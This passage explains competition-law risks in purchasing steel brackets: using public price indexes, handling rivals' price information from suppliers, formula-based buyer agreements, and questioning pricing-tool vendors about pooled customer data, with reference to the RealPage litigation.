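The bracket buyer can learn from a public steel index that steel prices have risen by 15%, but not how much of that rise a rival has agreed to pay. Kennelly calls it natural for competitors to watch one another's publicly available prices. Under one judgment in the RealPage litigation, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, a paid subscription does not by itself make information nonpublic, so an index that costs money can still count as public.

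The buyer's own quotes also carry little risk. But the buyer should be careful if a supplier volunteers that a named competitor pays 10.20, and should not pass one supplier's quote to a competing manufacturer.

Buyers who agree on how to use data can break competition law even if the data are public. If rival manufacturers agree to accept price increases of no more than half of any rise in the steel index, they have agreed on a formula for the prices they pay. The U.S. Department of Justice says such an agreement can be illegal even if the final prices differ. Each manufacturer can still choose that formula independently.

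Before buying a tool, a company can ask the vendor whether the bracket's maximum would change if the vendor deleted every other customer's prices and settings. If it would, the company's lawyers need to know whose prices those are, how old they are, and whether any of those customers compete with the company.
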